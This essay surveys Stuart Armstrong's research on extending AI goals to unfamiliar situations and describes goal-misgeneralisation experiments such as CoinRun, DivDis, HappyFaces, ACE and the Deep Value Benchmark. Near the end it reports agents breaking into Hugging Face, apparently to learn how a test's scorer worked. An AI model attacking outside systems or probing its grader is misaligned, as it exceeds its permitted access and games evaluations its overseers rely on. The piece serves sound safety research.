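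The score still depends on how the model divides situations. If it distinguished a million types of happy person, each type would be about as improbable as the robot. A situation with zero probability under the model would get an infinite penalty. Armstrong therefore suggests grouping similar situations and perhaps capping the penalty.

A more serious problem is that the agent will try to keep everything as it was. If the date is one of its features, every day after training differs from its training data. Armstrong describes a driverless car that learns from past trips to the airport. In every trip, the passengers arrived alive, with their luggage, in a yellow car, so the trips contain no evidence that survival matters more than the car's colour.

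Adding training examples can help define the goal. If the data include humanoid robots labeled as bad, the reward will reflect the difference between them and humans. Designers can also choose which features may vary. For example, they can let time pass without a penalty, and let a car go faster than before as long as it has no accidents or speeding tickets. They could let a medical AI treat healthy digestion and brain activity as separate, and concentrate on brain activity.

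Armstrong applies the same idea to Yudkowsky's story about someone who wishes for a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. Examples of her outside the building show her alive, breathing and free of pain, so the genie should preserve these features. The rescue could still succeed if she were covered in soot or worried about her house.

He warns that each feature the designers free gives the agent another way to go wrong. The designers also have to know which features matter, so this method gives the agent their judgement rather than replacing it.

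### Finding someone to ask and stopping safely

An instruction to "ask the programmers" also depends on some model, so a change of model can leave the agent unable to find them. The agent could keep its old model running until it gets an answer. An everyday model is good enough to find a programmer in an office, even if it is wrong about atoms. Alternatively, the instruction could specify a particular terminal, since the symbols it sends don't depend on the agent's model of physics. But an agent that prefers one answer might take control of the terminal. Neither approach helps much if the programmers have changed, for instance if one of them now exists as several copies that disagree.

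Stopping in unfamiliar situations looks simpler, and it is the safety design that Armstrong thinks people could already deploy, but it is safe only if the delay does no harm. Lava in a simulated grid doesn't move, so an agent can safely stop near it. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient, and a heating agent that switches everything off in January may let the pipes freeze. "Stop" can also be ambiguous, since the heating agent could turn the boiler off or leave it at its current setting.

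The best time to look for disagreement is therefore before starting anything that is hard to interrupt. Suppose the surgical robot can use a fast method worth 6 or a slow one worth 4, and there is a 10% chance that its goal will become underdefined partway through. Stopping then costs 50 with the fast method but only 2 with the slow one, which has natural pauses. The expected values are

fast: 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 0.4

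slow: 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4.

A robot in the middle of surgery can follow a plan people agreed on in advance, such as closing the wound and calling a surgeon. Such plans work better for familiar emergencies than for unfamiliar ones, because people write them using the concepts of the old model.

### Staying out of ambiguous situations

An agent can avoid some of these choices. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong proposes an automatic penalty for situations where the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer all hold. His main example is a race of beings made to enjoy slavery. If they already exist, freeing them may do them no good, and changing their desires by force might wrong them in another way. It is much easier not to create them and to use robots without consciousness instead.

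The penalty applies only by default, so other preferences can outweigh it. Armstrong points out that traditional assumptions about sexuality have already broken down, and that people may be happy with the result on reflection. He accepts that the penalty favours the status quo, but thinks prudence is better while the agent is still working out what people value.

One reader argued that the penalty on ambiguous options follows from ordinary statistics. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one it has overrated. Suppose it has 500 familiar options and 500 ambiguous ones, all equally good, but its errors are typically ten times as large for the ambiguous ones. It will almost certainly choose an ambiguous option and get less than it expected. Lowering its estimates for ambiguous options corrects for this. Armstrong first said he would think about the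 argument, and about four years later he said he agreed.

The statistical argument supports penalizing uncertainty, not change itself. Another reader tested the preference for the status quo by reversing the question. If we already lived in a world where everyone's desires fitted together but nobody could conceive of liberty, should we change it into ours? If we would refuse to change either world into the other, we may just be attached to what we already have. The reader found these cases ambiguous and concluded that some bias towards the status quo was justified, but still worried about locking it in.

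Armstrong replied that we can prefer that such beings never exist without wanting to change them if they do. He added that he was trying to work out the values of actual people, so their current values have special status. This is a reasonable defence of the penalty as a temporary rule for an agent that might be wrong about what people want. It is a less convincing defence of a permanent rule, because people may later want to enter a situation that the agent still treats as too strange.

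## Experiments with trained AI systems

Most of the agents discussed so far are hypothetical. Researchers have also trained real systems on examples that fit two goals equally well, then changed the situation so that the goals required different behaviour.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 only for collecting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the monsters and ran competently to the far right, but they generally ignored the coin.

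Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward throughout training, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

A program generated a new layout for each training level, but the coin's position never changed, and the agents needed variety in that. Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere. Agents in a maze needed more variety. Those that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using that location as a guide until the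 region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

It is hard to say which wrong goal the CoinRun agents had learned, because "run right" and "reach the wall" also lead to the same behavior throughout training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran on through it every time. The training method also uses a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The part that chose actions and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals. This is a problem for translating a trained agent's goal into a new model, because the agent may have no single goal.

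In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given them no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned, and a different network might have chosen the line.

This can happen even when two rules don't match perfectly in training. In a third game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

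These experiments provide little evidence about agents that change their own models. The networks learned nothing during the tests and gained no new features, so the moved coin is closer to the white cat than to the discovery of quantum physics. Armstrong told AXRP that he sees a continuum from a car painted a new colour to a change of ontology. CoinRun is near the painted-car end. A person who knew what the coin was for could easily extend the goal, but the agents had no way to notice that it needed extending.

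### Learning several rules at once

Ordinary training produces one rule even when several fit the examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition, and it will then do worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

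Their method, DivDis, learns several rules and then chooses between them. It needs labelled examples from the old situation and unlabelled examples from the new one. A single network has several outputs, called *heads*, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

Σᵢ error(i) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(i; j) + λ₂ Σᵢ imbalance(i).

The first term trains every head to answer the labelled examples correctly. In the second, I(i; j) is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The third term discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled example the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

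Penalising mutual information between the heads' answers pushes the heads towards different features. Rewarding disagreement might not, because a head could disagree with another everywhere by using the same feature and always giving the opposite answer. The penalty discourages this because each head's answers would be completely predictable from the other's, so their mutual information would be high.

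Suppose all the labelled pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The program then finds the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as one of a cow in a desert, and a person labels a few of them. The program keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, after removing every training example of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels, scored 82.4%. Two networks trained independently scored 34.8%, and using labelled examples to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. The labels helped little because both networks had probably learned to rely on the background.

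In these tests, DivDis did better with four labels from the new situation than two other methods did with 128. It also scored 90.4% at recognising tumours in images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best rival. But it isn't reliably better than other methods. On the original version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while the best rival scored 81.1% when researchers could tune it using information about the groups and 40.6% when they couldn't.

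DivDis is a practical way to produce the rival interpretations that an alarm for underdefined goals would compare, but it first needs examples from the new situation. Collecting unlabelled pictures is harmless, but an agent that explores an unfamiliar situation to learn how interpretations of its goal might diverge could do damage before it finds an ambiguity to ask about.

### Happy faces and sad words

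In 2022 Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong then worked, released HappyFaces, a test of the same ability. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the task. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which expression or word each unlabelled picture contains.

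The *mix rate* is the proportion of conflicting pictures in the unlabelled set. The task is harder at a low mix rate because fewer pictures separate the two features. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses a closely related measure, the *spurious ratio*, which is the share of examples on which a misleading rule agrees with the right one. The spurious ratio is 1 in the labelled HappyFaces pictures. In the unlabelled pictures, it is 0.9 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.5 at 50%.

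A short calculation suggests why DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%. If half the faces smile and half the words are "HAPPY", the correct answers about expressions and words then have no mutual information. At a mix rate of 10%, they have

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

DivDis penalises this overlap, so it pushes its heads away from the two classifiers people want. Aligned AI reported that its own method was 92.5% accurate at a mix rate of 10%, and about 90% on average for mix rates from 0 to 30%. The floor for comparison is 75%, because an algorithm whose two classifiers both learned to read the words would get all the words right and half the expressions.

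One reader thought the task was essentially a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the pictures into four clusters and find the two that match the labelled data. One classifier would then label the first remaining cluster happy and the second sad, and another would do the reverse. The reader didn't expect this simple method to win, but it shows that the benchmark doesn't require a general understanding of goals.

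It also shows that two classifiers may be too few. C and D could both count as happy if either a smile or the word "HAPPY" is enough, or both as sad if happiness requires both. These two rules fit the labelled pictures as well as the original two do. If a person says that a smiling face marked "SAD" is sad, this rules out only two of the four. The benchmark's designers had already decided that expression and wording were the features that mattered.

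Armstrong acknowledged to AXRP that counting two features is a human judgement. He gave the example of a classifier trained on pictures of one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also work as a feature. If the new pictures include a zero above a one, the useful features are the whole digits. If the left and right halves of digits vary separately, other features become useful. New data can therefore show which features vary separately, as Armstrong's account of splintering requires, but somebody still has to decide which of them matter.

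### Aligned AI's return to CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to an agent. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), started with the same kind of training. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps of each.

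ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right side of the level. A person looked at one high-scoring picture for each candidate and chose the correct candidate. ACE then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. A "prudent" version received no human answer and maximised the average of the two candidates.

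The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels. Some coins lie on the way to the right, so they also measured a baseline policy that only ran and jumped to the right.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

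ACE's behavior in individual levels suggests that it was pursuing the coin. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while ACE went back for the coin. In another, monsters stood near the coin. The standard agent stayed away from them, but ACE jumped straight to the coin.

With so many test levels, the differences are too large to be chance variation between levels. But they could partly reflect practice, because ACE trained further in the new levels and the standard agent didn't. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same 100,000 extra steps while rewarding it for running right. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The prudent version works only if one course of action can do reasonably well under both candidate goals, which is easier when the goals are to reach a coin and to reach a wall than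 when they directly conflict.

Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as using no new reward information. This is true of the prudent version, but the best result needed a person to choose the reward, which is still impressively little help. Langosco and colleagues fixed the same problem by moving the coin in 2% of training levels, but they had to know that its position mattered. ACE detected the ambiguity on its own, although it was tested on a game whose ambiguity was already well known.

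Outsiders can't easily check how it did so. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman had earlier reported applying Aligned AI's technology to an old story about a network that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the weather. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would appear in a forthcoming paper. The 2023 CoinRun paper describes ACE's inputs and outputs but calls the algorithm proprietary. In August 2026, Armstrong wrote that he had results on goal misgeneralisation that, to his knowledge, no other approach had achieved. He called his initial results promising and declined to share all the details of his plan.

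ACE comes closer than the original experiment to handling a change of model. It goes back to its training data when new data show that two features can separate, as Armstrong recommended in 2020. But the game contains the same coins, walls and monsters throughout, so ACE never has to extend a goal to something its training data may not have recorded, like the palladium inside a rube.

### Do language models pick up values or surface preferences?

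Language models can face the same ambiguity in a single conversation. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that has seen these choices could recommend either doctors who explain things well or doctors in family medicine.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a large test made up of cases like this. Each case has two values, v₁ and v₂, and two surface preferences, s₁ and s₂. The values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The surface preferences include whether an AI addresses people formally or informally.

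The test has two steps:

- The prompt gives a model 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user chooses an option with v₁ and s₁ over one with v₂ and s₂. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first.
- The model then predicts the user's choice between v₁ with s₂ and v₂ with s₁. In the example, the choice is now between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that puts justice first.

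Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models and measured the proportion of predictions that followed the underlying value. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models averaged 0.30 across about 105,000 answers. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason step by step, and telling them explicitly to follow the underlying value.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
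|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Every model followed the surface preference more often than the value. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Reasoning also lowered the scores, and the models' explanations often mentioned the surface features. The number of examples made almost no difference, as we should expect if both rules fit every example, because forty ambiguous choices contain no more information about which rule is right than five do.

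For the same reason, a low score isn't clearly a mistake. A user who always picks the formal assistant may just like formality. Formality is also easier to see in a short description than a commitment to avoiding harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. They designed a worst case in which the two features match perfectly, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the scores.

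The result with the explicit instruction is more troubling, because the average rose only to 0.33 even though the instruction removed the doubt about which kind of rule to use. The models could recognise the values when told which ones the options represented, so the difficulty seems to be in working out the value from the examples. People who were told the user's value predicted the choice in 91% of 200 trials, but their task was easier than the models', so this doesn't show how well people would do with only the examples.

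Performance also varied around the average, depending on the user's value. Models followed that value in 51% of cases when it was tradition and 42% when it was universalism, and did worst with fidelity and self-improvement. An assistant with this pattern would extend some people's values more reliably than others'.

All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Each model could also answer only "Option A" or "Option B", so it couldn't point out that both rules fitted or ask the user a question. The benchmark therefore measures which interpretation a model prefers, not whether it would notice the ambiguity.

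The models didn't have to learn a new concept either, since they had already encountered justice and formality in training. The test combines familiar features in a new way, similar to the case of the AI that had learned to make people happy and to enforce the law but had never had to do both at once.

### Armstrong's programme and its critics

Armstrong intends each of the three stages of his August 2026 research programme to be useful on its own. An AI that only recognises when something new is relevant to values can stop before it does harm. If it can also identify the relevant concepts, it can ask a useful question. Once it can extend values itself, it needs less and less help.

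Armstrong distinguishes three ways a system can generalise. *Naive* generalisation applies the old rule unchanged. For example, a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves were on snow may call any animal on a light background a wolf. In *guided* generalisation, people keep correcting the system. He wants *explicit* generalisation, in which the system can extend its own concepts and human oversight is helpful but not essential.

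He claims that language models lack this ability and will probably not develop it. He argues that they are good at discussing moral concepts once someone has supplied the right ones, but not at checking whether a description leaves out something important. A writer can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by omitting the central facts. His plucked-chicken prompt was meant to show this weakness, but it is a single anecdote about one model.

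The Deep Value Benchmark gives his claim some support, since the models usually picked the more superficial feature. But their scores varied and rose slightly with instructions, so the results are at least as consistent with a weak ability as with none. One reader who commented on his posts similarly thought that language models generalise worse than people, but that people tend to overestimate the gap. The reader also suggested that household robots would be a better test than most benchmarks, because homes are full of unfamiliar situations and developers have less training data for them.

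Armstrong distrusts benchmarks for a related reason. A network trained on enough pictures of wolves and dogs will stop misclassifying them because of snow, but he says this only brings the test within the range of its training. He wants benchmarks that control which information and methods a system can use. Without such controls, he could attribute any success to training data, so it is hard to see what could count against his claim. He says the programme doesn't depend on that claim, and he thinks the work will become more urgent if language models start to generalise well.

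Another reader asked what the research would involve, and suggested training models on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems. Armstrong answered that transcripts would help with the third stage but not with the first two, because people don't notice unfamiliar situations by reasoning in words. He pointed to the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts, who often make judgements without such reasoning. A reader replied that brains are neural networks too, and don't work by magic. Armstrong agreed that they don't, but thinks their ability has a structure that current networks lack and that researchers could copy.

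The same reader asked how anyone would check that an AI's actions served its moral goals. Armstrong expects a good theory to let researchers test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any person. This is plausible for preferences that people already have, since researchers could compare the AI's answers with people's own. It is less clear what they would compare the answers with when people haven't settled a question.

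Researchers could test the first two stages more directly by changing an agent's world model partway through a task. They could train a sorting robot to recognise rubes by colour and shape, then give it a metal detector. If the training rubes all contained palladium and some new red cubes did not, the researchers could record whether the robot rechecked its old examples, asked a useful question or carried on sorting by colour. For a language-model agent, a company could redefine "customer" halfway through a job, so that the person who pays is no longer the person who uses the product. The test should also include changes that don't matter, because an agent that stopped after every change would be useless.

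Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. The critic who cited the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 thought the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Such an incident would be evidence about model change only if investigators could establish whether the agents had believed their targets were part of a simulation, and what they did when they met evidence that the targets were real.

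### Why the research could make AI more capable

Armstrong warns that research on value generalisation will probably make AI systems more capable as well as safer. To extend a goal such as "make people happy", an AI has to learn how smiles, hormones and reports of happiness are related, and how each could change. It also has to work out how easily it could maximise each candidate goal, since a goal that suddenly becomes very easy to maximise may be a poor proxy. An AI that can do this for happiness can do it for any intermediate goal, such as acquiring money, so the method would help it pursue almost any aim even as its world model changes.

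He doesn't think the benefit also works in reverse, since better prediction sometimes means dropping concepts that a goal depends on. He says he will look for methods that extend values without increasing capabilities, but he isn't optimistic about finding them. One reader saw this as less of a problem because they didn't expect his research to improve capabilities much.

Armstrong concludes that the work should start early, while AI systems are weaker and easier to control. He wants to do it in a company, partly so that dangerous results can stay secret. He proposes that an independent ethics board own the company's inventions and be able to block their use, but admits that the board would have little power if employees were ready to leave and continue the research elsewhere.

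Secrecy would also make the safety claims harder to check. Other researchers can rerun the CoinRun and DivDis experiments, but not the ACE ones, because the creators of CoinRun and DivDis published their code. If Armstrong is right about the danger, he has a reason to withhold a successful method, and outsiders will then have to judge it mainly by results his company reports.
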